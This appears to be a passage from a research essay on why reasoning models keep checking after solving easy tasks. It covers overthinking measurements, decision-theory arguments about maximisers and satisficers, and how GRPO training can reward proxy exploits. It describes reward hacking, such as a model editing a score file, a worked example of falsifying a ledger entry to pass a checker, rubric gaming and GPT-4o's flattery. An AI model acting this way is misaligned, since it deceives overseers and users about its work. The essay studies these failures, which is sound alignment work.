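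In another experiment, they inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 points where the model had the right answer. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the false correction. So some of the checking that looks wasteful on an easy problem also lets the model recover from errors.

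On MATH500, the two sides are closer than they seem. Zhou and colleagues found that oracle stopping would gain at most 1.8 points in their smaller model and 2.5 points in a larger one. Guan and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.8 points on the same problems. The large losses come from science, programming and image tasks, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

Hindsight probably inflates those losses. An oracle that examines every cut counts a success whenever the model passes through the right answer, even by luck. But lucky guesses are unlikely to account for most of the harm that Caldarella and colleagues found. Luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where a random guess is often right, yet they found harmful overthinking in only 11% of multiple-choice cases, compared with 24% of cases where the model had to write its own answer.

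The mathematics results are probably the better guide to a task such as matching forty clean invoices, because both kinds of task have definite answers that the model usually gets right. These results suggest that a model would often keep reasoning after it had the answer, which would mainly use extra tokens and only occasionally reduce accuracy.

### What the surplus reasoning contains

Most of the surplus is repetition. Min and colleagues describe models rechecking, rephrasing, and rederiving conclusions they have already established. They trained a small detector to compare each reasoning step with the one before it and flag steps that add nothing new. Stopping when the detector flagged a step and the answer was stable reduced tokens by 26.2% on average while preserving accuracy. If the later steps had contained much new work, cutting them should have reduced accuracy.

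Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) look for overthinking in *Know When to Stop* using six simple markers: repeated phrases, expressions of doubt, changes of approach, self-contradictions, numbers calculated at least three times, and answers that are unusually long for the question. Changes of approach were the best single sign of failure and were more than four times as common in wrong attempts as in right ones. But the markers describe entire attempts, including those that never reached a correct answer, so they are only a rough guide to what models do after reaching one.

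The re-checking also rarely changes the answer. Research reviewed by Hu and colleagues suggests that when models reflect on their work, they mostly confirm the answer they already have. In Guan and colleagues' cuts, later steps increasingly left accuracy unchanged. Among the late steps that did change it, a growing share lowered it.

None of this looks like an attempt to exploit a proxy, because the extra text in the reported examples is about the problem, not about how the answer will be scored. A model might recheck because it is still uncertain, as in over-verification, or because training has made rechecking a habit. The text looks much the same in both cases.

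However, models have little opportunity to exploit a proxy in these experiments. The mathematics problems are scored on the final answer, so a model that has the right answer can't raise its score any further. It also has no grading script to read, ledger to alter or user to impress. The markers that Lee and colleagues use would detect a passage about pleasing the grader only if it happened to be repetitive or hesitant. The overthinking studies are therefore good evidence that models keep going after they have an answer, but very little evidence about what they would do if they could still raise their score on a proxy.

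The Jacobian lens can help look for such motives because it can detect concepts that never appear in the text. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. The model was avoiding the task, so this case doesn't show what a model does with spare capacity after finishing one. A more direct test would give a model an easy task and an editable score, then apply the lens to its reasoning after it reaches a correct answer.

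### How models learn to stop

A reasoning model stops when the end marker becomes the most attractive next token, so developers can change when it stops by changing how attractive the marker is. Song and colleagues do this without any retraining. At the end of each sentence, they compare the probability of the marker with that of the likeliest token that would continue the reasoning, and they stop the model when

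log(*p*<sub>continue</sub> / *p*<sub>stop</sub>) ≤ *τ*

With *τ* = 0.1, the setting for most of their models, the reasoning ends once the best continuation is at most about 10.5% more likely than stopping. The paper shows that this rule is equivalent to giving the model a fixed reward for choosing the marker. A higher *τ* means a larger reward and less reasoning.

The rule gives the model a small push towards stopping. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it cut reasoning by 18.9% on easy grade-school problems, and accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.8%. On the harder 2024 AIME problems, it cut reasoning by 33.5%, and accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.2%.

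Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach models to overthink through the way it assigns credit. In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts each problem several times. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem and gives every token in the attempt the same credit. If a correct attempt contains 300 useful tokens followed by 700 of needless checking, training reinforces all 1,000 equally.

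One remedy is to reward shorter correct answers. Lee and colleagues tested a bonus in which the shortest correct attempt in a group gets an extra 0.2, a correct attempt twice as long gets 0.1, and a wrong attempt gets nothing. This rewards the model for stopping once it is confident enough, but it also discouraged useful checking. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 58.5%, compared with 61.8% after ordinary GRPO, and the model became worse at correcting its own mistakes.

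The paper's method, DASH, assigns credit to separate stretches of reasoning. It finds each point where the model commits to an answer and compares that answer with the correct one. Reasoning that first reaches the right answer gets full credit, and each repeated confirmation gets less. Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer gets a penalty that grows with the length of the stretch. Adding DASH to a refined version of GRPO raised average accuracy across four sets of mathematics problems from 58.1% to 59.5%. This modest gain suggests that training can discourage pointless checking without discouraging all checking.

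Some commercial models also have an effort setting, which lets a customer ask for more or less reasoning. A developer can train a model to follow this setting by stating the effort level in the prompt and penalizing each token more heavily when the level is low. The model then learns a different stopping point for each level. A low setting reduces the surplus on easy work, but the customer has to know that the work is easy in order to choose it.

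Models also adjust their effort without being told to. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise a problem's difficulty in their early layers and reflect more on harder problems. But the adjustment is unreliable: effort rises with difficulty up to a point and then falls, even when the model has tokens left. The length of the reasoning can also depend on how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than on how hard it is, so a model might reason at length about an easy invoice in an unfamiliar format.

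In Anthropic's June figures, building an app took roughly fifteen times as many tokens as a typical explanation. The counts include the finished product as well as the reasoning, and an app is much longer than an explanation, so the figures don't show how soon Claude stops reasoning when a request is easy.

Rewards for brevity can also favor cheating when the score is only a proxy. Suppose reconciling accounts honestly takes 2,000 tokens and entering a false balancing figure takes 200. If the checker passes both, the bonus Lee and colleagues tested would be 0.02 for the honest work and 0.2 for the false entry.

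## Whether an agent with a finite goal has reason to stop

Reasoning models often continue after they have settled on an answer, and the measurements don't show whether they do so from habit or calculation. We can use decision theory to work out when calculation would lead an agent to continue. In decision theory, an agent has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Premise 3 then becomes a question about what such an agent does when it has probably achieved a finite goal.

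### A million paperclips and a full cauldron

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would use up the world's resources to make them, and Bostrom thinks that asking for exactly one million instead would not fix this. John Danaher quotes the passage in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). An AI that reasons well about evidence never assigns zero probability to having fallen short, because it knows about the paperclips only through senses and records that could be wrong. More work makes failure slightly less likely, so if the AI cares about nothing else, it always does better to keep working than to stop.

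The extra work depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal is to make at least a million paperclips, the AI can make spares. If the goal is exactly a million, a spare would spoil the result, so the AI has to count and inspect instead. Bostrom imagines the AI building a huge computer to rule out obscure ways it might have failed. The size of the goal makes no difference. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, describes the same behavior with a goal of ten paperclips.

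Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, spells out the reasoning more exactly. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Arbital supposes that the broomstick maximises expected utility and has what looks like a safe goal:

1. The utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise.
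2. The expected utility of a plan is therefore the probability that the plan gets the cauldron full enough in time.
3. The broomstick pours until the cauldron looks full. But its cameras or its memory may be faulty, so it gives success a probability slightly below 1.
4. Another bucket raises that probability a little, so the broomstick pours it.
5. The same reasoning applies after that bucket, and after every later one.

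Step 3 relies on Cromwell's rule, which tells a reasoner never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim that evidence could count for or against. The result is an endless series of plans *π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>, *π*<sub>3</sub> and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

*P*(full | *π*<sub>1</sub>) < *P*(full | *π*<sub>2</sub>) < *P*(full | *π*<sub>3</sub>) < … < 1

No plan in the series is the best one, so the broomstick works as hard as it can. How much work it does depends on its capacity rather than the size of the cauldron, so a stronger broomstick causes a bigger flood.

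Goodhart's law can therefore apply even to easy tasks, where the score soon reaches its maximum. The broomstick's score can't exceed 1, but the probability of getting that score can still rise, and an expected-utility maximiser has reason to pursue every increase.

### When another check is worth its cost

So far, the extra work has been free. Let *p* be the agent's probability that it has done the task properly, and *p*′ the probability after one more check, including the repair of any error the check reveals. If success is worth *V* and the check costs *c*, stopping now is worth *pV* and checking once more is worth *p*′*V* − *c*. The agent should continue only while

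(*p*′ − *p*)*V* > *c*

*p*′ is higher than *p* only because the agent would fix a mistake if it found one. If an agent's beliefs fit its evidence, looking at the work can't by itself be expected to raise its confidence, because possible good news balances possible bad news. An agent that can no longer change the ledger therefore has no reason to reread it.

Suppose a model has matched the forty invoices and is 99% sure that all the matches are right. Each further check halves its remaining doubt. Success adds 1 to the model's utility, and each check subtracts 0.001.

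| Check | Belief before | Belief after | Gain | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.99875 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | No |

The model checks three times and hands over the list. If checking costs nothing, the fourth check is worth making, and so is every check after it, so the model never stops. (A real program might. If it stored its belief as an ordinary 64-bit number, rounding would turn that belief into exactly 1 after about fifty checks.)

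Spare capacity therefore gives the model less reason to stop, but how much less depends on how quickly the gains from checking shrink. If the penalty for each check falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the model in this example makes thirteen checks instead of three, because each halving of the penalty adds only one check. If the checks were less effective, reducing the doubt to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original size, the model would check twice at the higher penalty and 99 times at the lower one.

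Even a small penalty for using resources rules out the extreme plans. The model began with a doubt of 0.01, so checking can add at most 0.01 to its expected utility. It would never build a giant computer to confirm forty matches if its objective included a realistic penalty for doing so. Bostrom allows for this in his earlier version of the argument, where an AI that wants 32 paperclips keeps testing them only as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

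Repeating a real check rarely keeps halving the doubt, because each repetition has the same blind spots. If the bank file is missing its last page, the model can reread it a hundred times without discovering the problem. To become more certain, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as a reply from the supplier or access to the bank's own records. This is why the plans in the thought experiments get more laborious as well as more repetitive. Over-verification then does more than waste tokens, since the model may have to do things that nobody asked for to get the evidence.

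The cost *c* must be a cost to the agent itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about its costs is a claim about its desires. He is responding to people who expect a superintelligent agent to seek more resources and technology because it could get them at little cost. A thousand extra tokens from a language model cost the firm money, but they enter the model's calculation only if its objective counts them. A model's efficiency alone therefore doesn't determine how strong a reason it has to stop, or whether it has one.

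A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* says that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never finished optimising. That is probably true, but it gives the owner a reason to stop the machine, not the machine a reason to stop itself. The owner also has to notice the waste, which is easier when the machine uses a power station's output than when it takes an extra minute to check its work on an invoice job.

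Over-verification supports premise 3, but premise 4 also requires an assumption about what the agent counts as success. If success means forty correct matches, the extra checks make the matches more reliable. If it means a pass from the checker, the agent has reason to make a pass more certain, which it could do by altering entries or tampering with the checker. The agent does extra work in both cases to be more certain of success, but that work exploits a proxy only in the second case.

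### Deadlines and caps

One proposed answer to over-verification is to limit the goal in time as well as in size. In Gallow's example, a superintelligent agent named Sia has only one goal, which is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology, because doing so would delay the milk.

Gallow uses the example to show that some possible desires give an agent no reason to seek power. He also proves that whenever two actions differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. But the example doesn't show that Sia would stop once she has delivered the milk, because she might then turn the Earth into a computer to confirm that she delivered it.

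Wanting the milk delivered as soon as possible doesn't give Sia a reason to stop after delivery, because only the time before delivery counts against her. Suppose there is a 2% chance that she has picked up the wrong carton, and that going back for another would take 20 minutes. Reading the label in the shop takes one minute and saves 0.4 minutes on average, so she doesn't do it. After the delivery, reading the label no longer delays the milk, so the 2% chance of a mistake gives her a reason to read it.

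If Sia's goal has a fixed time limit, such as ten minutes, Sia has succeeded or failed when the time runs out. Repairs made after that don't count, so by the stopping rule later checks are worthless. This is an improvement on a goal with no deadline, which could justify centuries of checking.

The broomstick also has a deadline, but the workshop still floods. If the broomstick fills the cauldron by 12:10, it has fifty minutes left in which every extra bucket raises the probability of success. A time limit prevents endless verification, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to stop when the task is done. The more capable an agent is relative to its task, the earlier it finishes and the more time it has left for excess work.

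A deadline also does not limit the effects of what the agent does before it. Anything the broomstick starts by 1 pm can continue afterwards, because its utility function ignores everything after that time.

Other caps work in a similar way. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggest limiting the computing cycles and energy an AI can use and the area it can affect. Such caps limit the surplus but don't give the agent a reason to leave any of it unused. If a model may use 10,000 tokens without penalty, a maximiser with 2,000 left will use them for checking. A small penalty per token could make it stop earlier.

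A repeated goal can give an agent such a reason to stop. Suppose an AI must make ten million paperclips every year. It could seize the world's resources to recount this year's batch, but people might resist and stop next year's production. After thousands of recounts, this risk is surely greater than the chance that the AI has miscounted, so another recount would do the goal more harm than good. The argument works well against drastic plans, but less well against one more unobtrusive check of the stock. It also requires a goal that extends beyond the current batch, so it doesn't apply to a model that treats each set of invoices as a separate job.

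The reading group's notes are more reassuring about small tasks. An agent with a short horizon and a goal that takes little effort to reach gains little from building infrastructure or improving its own intelligence, because it does better by working directly on the problem. In an office job with a token limit and few permissions, an agent that over-verifies would probably use up its token allowance rather than take over a data centre.

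### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A different approach is to make the agent a satisficer, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than a way to approximate maximising with less computation, because behaviour changes when the agent reaches its target. Studies of foraging animals show such a change. Animals tend to prefer variable food sources, which might provide enough, when they expect less than they need, and reliable sources when they expect more than they need.

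Whether a threshold limits an agent's effort depends on where it is placed. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents Simon's idea with a utility of 1 for any result above a reference point and 0 for anything else. The broomstick's utility function has almost exactly this form, and the broomstick never stops. If an agent maximises the probability of crossing the threshold, the threshold doesn't limit its effort.

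Arbital's solution is to apply the threshold to plans as well as outcomes. Its *expected-utility satisficer* accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It can find a plan that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out, and do no more. A plan with a 99.9% chance of success doesn't count as better than one with a 96% chance, so the agent has no reason to keep looking for a surer plan.

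The threshold has to be within reach, though. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studies a simple learning rule that gives each action the value

(share of past trials) × (average reward − target)

Suppose an agent has chosen action A in 60% of its trials and action B in 40%, with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. The agent values each action by subtracting the target from its average reward and multiplying the result by its share of trials. With a target of 0.6, A's value is 0.06 and B's is −0.04. The agent chooses A, which raises A's share and therefore its value, so the agent settles on A. With a target of 0.9, A's value is −0.12 and B's is −0.16. The agent again chooses A, but this time a larger share lowers A's value. When A's share reaches 70%, its value is −0.14 and B's is −0.12, so the agent switches to B. It keeps switching between the two, and B gets about a third of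 the trials although it is always the worse option.

More generally, the paper finds that exploration doesn't settle when the target is too high. A model that requires 99.99% certainty about the invoices, when the records can support only 99%, might keep looking for evidence much as a maximiser would. Satisficing gives the model a reason to stop only if its standard suits the task.

A reachable threshold doesn't rule out excess either. Flooding the workshop also has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, so the satisficer may choose it. Arbital acknowledges this and says the design still needs some restriction on effort and side effects. It also warns that a satisficing system could contain a maximiser, such as a process that improves memory efficiency as far as possible.

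Bostrom raises a similar objection to a 95% threshold. According to Danaher, Bostrom sees no guarantee that the AI would reach 95% in a way that people would find natural. Danaher isn't sure how much weight to give such possibilities. They might or might not become likely with a sufficiently advanced AI, and he finds it hard to say what standard of evidence should apply. For the invoices, at least, the natural way is easy for the model to find, and strange alternatives would usually take more work to invent. But the objection is fair, because the threshold gives the model no reason to choose the natural way.

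### Whether a satisficer stays one

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts that satisficing would last. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, he considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. For example, an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine is content when it is 90% sure that it has built ten. If this agent can rewrite itself, it can also reach the target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser's choices give at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, so if the satisficer has a plan that reaches the target, becoming a maximiser would reach it too. Rewriting itself may also be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

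A commenter, BruceyB, supplied a case in which a satisficer *has* to change. Sally's target is an expected nine paperclips, and she is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer, Sally knows she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

This is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect

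½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

She therefore meets her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

One reply is that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a complete strategy at the start, including a commitment to refuse the nine. In this case she would act exactly as a maximiser does. But she wouldn't become a maximiser in general, because when several strategies meet the target, she could still choose among them in her own way.

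Another reply, more relevant to easy tasks, is that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target gains nothing it needs by becoming a maximiser. The commenter who makes this point adds that a satisficer would often lack that expectation, and Sally's case depends on that. But an overqualified system has it almost by definition, since its ordinary way of working already gives it a high chance of success. On forty clean invoices, Armstrong's argument shows that the model *could* become a maximiser without missing its target, but not that it would have to.

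Other commenters would define satisficing by putting the limit inside the utility function, so that the agent maximises the expected value of min(paperclips, 9). This prevents some absurd gambles. Armstrong's original agent, which considers only the expected number of paperclips, would accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is ten. With the limit inside the utility function, the gamble is almost worthless. But the agent is then a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and Armstrong says such an agent might obsessively count the paperclips it already has. He and one of his critics eventually agreed that their remaining dispute was about words.

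A satisficer could also cause trouble without changing itself, by building a maximiser to do the work or a simpler machine to gather resources. This helper might keep running after the satisficer had finished. Present-day agents that can start other agents have a small version of this problem if nobody tells the helpers when to stop. But a satisficer might avoid ambitious plans because they would provoke opposition, and a modest request would be more likely to succeed.

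The discussion also covered a kind of satisficer that has a reason *not* to check its work. If the agent must reach its threshold and never let its expected utility fall below it again, it could blind itself or switch itself off, because its confidence can't fall if no new information arrives. An invoice model built this way would have reason not to recheck its matches, since it might find an error. For a firm that wants correct books, this may be worse than over-verification.

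### Leaving the choice to the tie-breaker

Armstrong later came to think it was a more serious problem that the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which acceptable plan it will choose. He imagines one that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a paperclip. The satisficer could press the button and stop, but it would also meet the target if it turned itself into a maximiser or wrote an enormous piece of fan fiction before pressing the button. Its designer has to add a separate requirement that it do only the minimum, which people assume a satisficer does already.

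A satisficer can accept any plan that meets its target, including one with extra activity. Some commenters object that an agent wouldn't do extra things unless it gained utility from them, but that describes how a maximiser chooses. In practice, a satisficer's choice would depend on details of the search, such as which adequate plan it considered first. Armstrong expects exact ties to be rare for maximisers, whereas a satisficer may have a huge number of acceptable plans.

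A designer might break the ties by speed, since people usually want results quickly. Armstrong replies that the agent would then be maximising speed. On the invoice job, this rule could be good if an acceptable plan has to deliver real matches. If a plan only has to pass the checker, the rule favours the false balancing figure, as a penalty on computation does.

A satisficer that accepts any expected total above its target may still maximise. Requiring the expected total to equal the target doesn't ensure a sensible plan either, because the average can match the target even if every possible result misses it. For example, an agent that must make ten paperclips on average could toss a coin and make either none or twenty. Its designer would still need a further rule to choose the sensible plan.

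The case for slack in *Aligned AI Needs Slack* has the same gap. The post claims that an agent with a utility function has no slack because the function picks out a single best state of the world, but not every utility function does. The broomstick's function gives the maximum score to any outcome in which the cauldron is at least 90% full, whether the workshop is tidy or flooded, so it is already about as tolerant of outcomes as the post recommends. The broomstick floods the workshop because it still prefers a higher *probability* of success. Making it indifferent between plans would remove that pressure, but would bring back the objection that the tie-breaker then determines which plan it chooses.

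A commenter on the post suggests having the AI pursue each part of its goal less precisely. In the invoice job, the firm could accept totals that agree to within £20. The model would then not need to alter the books to hide the £12 overcharge. But the wider tolerance also lets honest errors through, and it leaves open what the model should do with its remaining time.

### Models that may not maximise anything

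All of this assumes an agent that compares plans by expected utility, and a trained neural network may not work like that. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes the assumption as a requirement that, for some utility function, the agent follows a strategy with the highest expected utility available in every possible decision. This is compatible with any final goal, but it requires a great deal of consistency. The agent must rank its prospects the same way regardless of the other options on offer and its own past choices. A model whose choices change when someone rewords the options doesn't meet this standard.

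The usual argument for the assumption comes from coherence theorems, which derive expected-utility maximisation from axioms about an agent's preferences. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains these theorems but points out the serious drawback that they assume unlimited computation, so the agent can update all its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large set of possible futures. A real system can't do this, and has to stop deliberating before it has compared every plan.

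This weakens the broomstick argument, because deciding whether to check again also takes resources. Simon's work on bounded rationality starts from such limits. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies his ideas to AI agents and suggests judging a decision by the information, time and computation the agent had at the time. By that standard, a model that hands over the invoices at 99% can be acting correctly, even though a better plan exists. But this standard is for people who judge or design agents, and a model doesn't follow it automatically.

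*Math for AI safety* also describes an alternative from neuroscience, in which agents act to make their predictions about the world come true. Such an agent's goal is a probability distribution *g* over what it will observe, instead of a utility function. This doesn't remove the problem by itself, because *g* can be converted into a utility function. The paper gives the utility of a course of events as the sum of log *g*(*x*) over the observations *x* in it. An agent that strongly predicts a full cauldron could have much the same reason to keep pouring.

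Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI able to do novel science will be well described as acting to achieve goals. If so, a model that learned to pursue goals on hard problems might also do so on the invoices. But an agent can pursue a goal without maximising the probability of reaching it, as Arbital's satisficer does when it stops at a probability of 95%.

The objection therefore defeats the proof that a capable model *must* keep working, since the proof assumes an agent that values every increase in the probability of success and gives no weight to effort. It doesn't show that the model will stop. A network that never compares plans can still recheck its work out of habit, and will then stop wherever training has taught it to. If each extra check makes a reward slightly more likely and carries no penalty, training favours models that check more, even if none of them calculates an expected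 utility.

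## What training rewards once a task is solved

Whether training rewards extra work after success depends on how it turns scores into changes to the model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at one task. A program, a reward model or another AI model can score the attempts. Training converts each score into an *advantage*, then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

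If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

advantage<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − group mean) / group standard deviation

An attempt with a high score can still have a negative advantage. If an attempt scores 0.90 and the others in its group score 0.95, training makes that attempt less likely.

### When every attempt passes

Suppose the model reconciles the forty invoices four times during training, and a pass/fail checker gives each attempt a 1. The mean is 1, so each reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and *OR Else* (2026) explains that the method includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are 0, so training would treat an attempt that matched the invoices once and stopped the same as one that rechecked every match ten times.

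*DAPO* (2025), which describes a ByteDance training system, treats this as an efficiency problem. As a model improves, it solves more of its training tasks on every attempt, so fewer tasks contribute to learning. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this decline in a model with 7 billion parameters. The share of training data with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and the model's accuracy stopped improving at around the same time.

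A solved task can still have a small effect. Some versions of GRPO penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and this penalty dominated the changes to the model. *DAPO* omits the penalty, so a solved task has no direct effect there.

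When the advantage is zero, training neither rewards nor discourages extra work. If a model already tends to recheck its matches, training on the solved task doesn't change that habit. Training on other tasks still can, because it alters the same network.

This protection also depends on honest work receiving full reward. When a supplier has overcharged by £12, an honest reconciliation fails the checker. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, reports the overcharge in seven and alters the entries in one. The false ledger passes and the seven honest ones fail, so the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The false ledger gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each honest one gets −0.38. Training therefore pushes the model towards the exploit, even though the invoices are easy for it. If the model later alters the entries every time, all eight attempts pass and the advantages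 return to zero, so training does nothing to remove the exploit.

An outcome that occurs once in eight attempts gets a large advantage because it is far from the mean. In a group split four against four, every advantage is 1 or −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that dividing by the standard deviation favours tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The effect is limited with pass/fail rewards, because the standard deviation in a group of eight with mixed results is between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it therefore changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most about 1.5.

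### When the score can still rise

Now suppose the developer replaces the checker with a learned quality score, such as one from a reward model trained on people's preferences or an AI judge with a *rubric* (a written list of criteria). The model again produces four correct reconciliations, and their scores have a mean of 0.915 and a standard deviation of about 0.011.

| Quality score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
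|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| 0.91 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.93 | 0.015 | 1.34 |

Scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with a different formula, which would make the extremes −1.16 and 1.16.) If the four lists of matches are equally good, the training signal comes entirely from whatever earned the last few hundredths, which might be a longer covering note, an extra heading or a compliment on the firm's tidy records.

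If a wrong answer that scores 0 replaces the one that scored 0.90, the advantages become −1.73, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60. The gap between the answers that scored 0.91 and 0.93 shrinks from 1.79 to 0.05, so training now pushes almost entirely towards getting the matches right. Tan and colleagues describe the same effect in groups that mix right and wrong answers, where a single calculation of the advantage suppresses differences in quality.

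The type of score therefore matters on easy tasks. If honest work can earn the maximum score, a model that reliably solves the task has nothing more to learn from it. If the score can still rise after the task is solved, training acts on the small differences that remain between attempts. This effect is weaker on hard tasks because the model keeps failing them, and those failures affect the score more than differences in style do.

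The amplification comes from dividing by the standard deviation, a step that developers can leave out. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *What Broke &amp; Why* describes, only subtracts the mean. The four advantages would then range from −0.015 to 0.015, while a pass/fail task that the model solves half the time would give 0.5 and −0.5. Differences in style would affect training much less than the tasks the model still fails. But they would still push in the same direction, which could add up over a long training run.

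*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows how large the amplification can be when scores are fractions. The researchers trained models to recommend items, using lists of items that people had named. A recommendation that matches an item named by one of 40 people can receive the same advantage as one that matches an item named by all 40, if everything else in its group scores zero. In one run, training with such scores became unstable after about 850 steps. But another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its output, and the paper calls the fortyfold amplification a worst case.

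Random differences between scores shouldn't teach a model a consistent habit, because they favour a different feature each time. A consistent bias is more serious. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models that generate images. Reward models gave similar images very similar scores, and dividing by the spread of those scores turned tiny gaps into large advantages, which the researchers call "illusory". As training continued, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark pictures, so the image models had learned the biases of whichever reward model scored them.

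Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. This substantially reduced the problem in their experiments, partly because picking the better of two similar images is easier than scoring each one accurately. But pairwise comparison can't remove a consistent bias. If a judge always preferred the higher-scoring of any two reconciliations in the table, the win rates would be 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the advantages would again be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

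### Length, formatting and flattery

Once a language model has solved a task, surface features of its answer are the most likely source of the small gains in reward that remain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists long answers, elaborate formatting and agreement with the user as surface features that tend to go with high ratings. A model can often add these more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

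Training can greatly lengthen a model's answers. Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it only with an AI judge's rating of its reasoning (0, 0.5 or 1). Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps, but the answers then grew much longer without getting better. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's rating rose to its maximum of 1. By then the model was producing memorised filler unrelated to the questions.

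Rubrics may encourage long answers because they mostly reward including things rather than avoiding them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across 12,956 classified rubric items, 90.2% of the weight went to including something and 8.6% to avoiding something. After training, the model met 42.5% of the "include" criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the "avoid" criteria, down from 51.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These changes happened together, but that doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused them.

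A judge can also give credit for information that an answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on health questions, using a small AI model as the judge. Three stronger models also marked its answers, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. The training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell. On individual criteria, the training judge sometimes gave high marks for information that was completely absent from the answer.

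Developers have adjusted their methods to such problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used rules instead of learned reward models to check answers in mathematics, coding and logic. For general requests it did need a reward model, which it trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers of similar length to reduce the reward for length itself. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. In a longer trial, the reward had kept rising while the model's performance on competitive programming fell.

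The best-known case from a deployed product involves flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model praised users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Much of what people ask ChatGPT is easy for it, so many of the answers that users rated were probably close in accuracy. But the update included several changes, and the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from easy requests.

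Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a theory of when to expect flattery and padding. They suppose that a model divides limited effort between several qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and pleasantness. For each quality, let *w* be its true importance and *r* its weight in the reward, and let *λ* be the degree to which the reward, and not the true goal, drives the model. The distortion is then

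*D* = *λr*/*w* + (1 − *λ*)

With *λ* = 0.5, a quality weighted in the reward at twice its true importance has *D* = 1.5, and one with no weight in the reward has *D* = 0.5. The theory predicts too much effort on the first and too little on the second.

The proof assumes that more effort always improves every quality at least slightly. This assumption fails on an easy task, because forty correct matches can't become more correct. Further effort could only go into other qualities, such as the covering note, or go unused. This comes close to supporting premise 4, but it is a prediction from a model of effort rather than a finding from measurements of trained systems.

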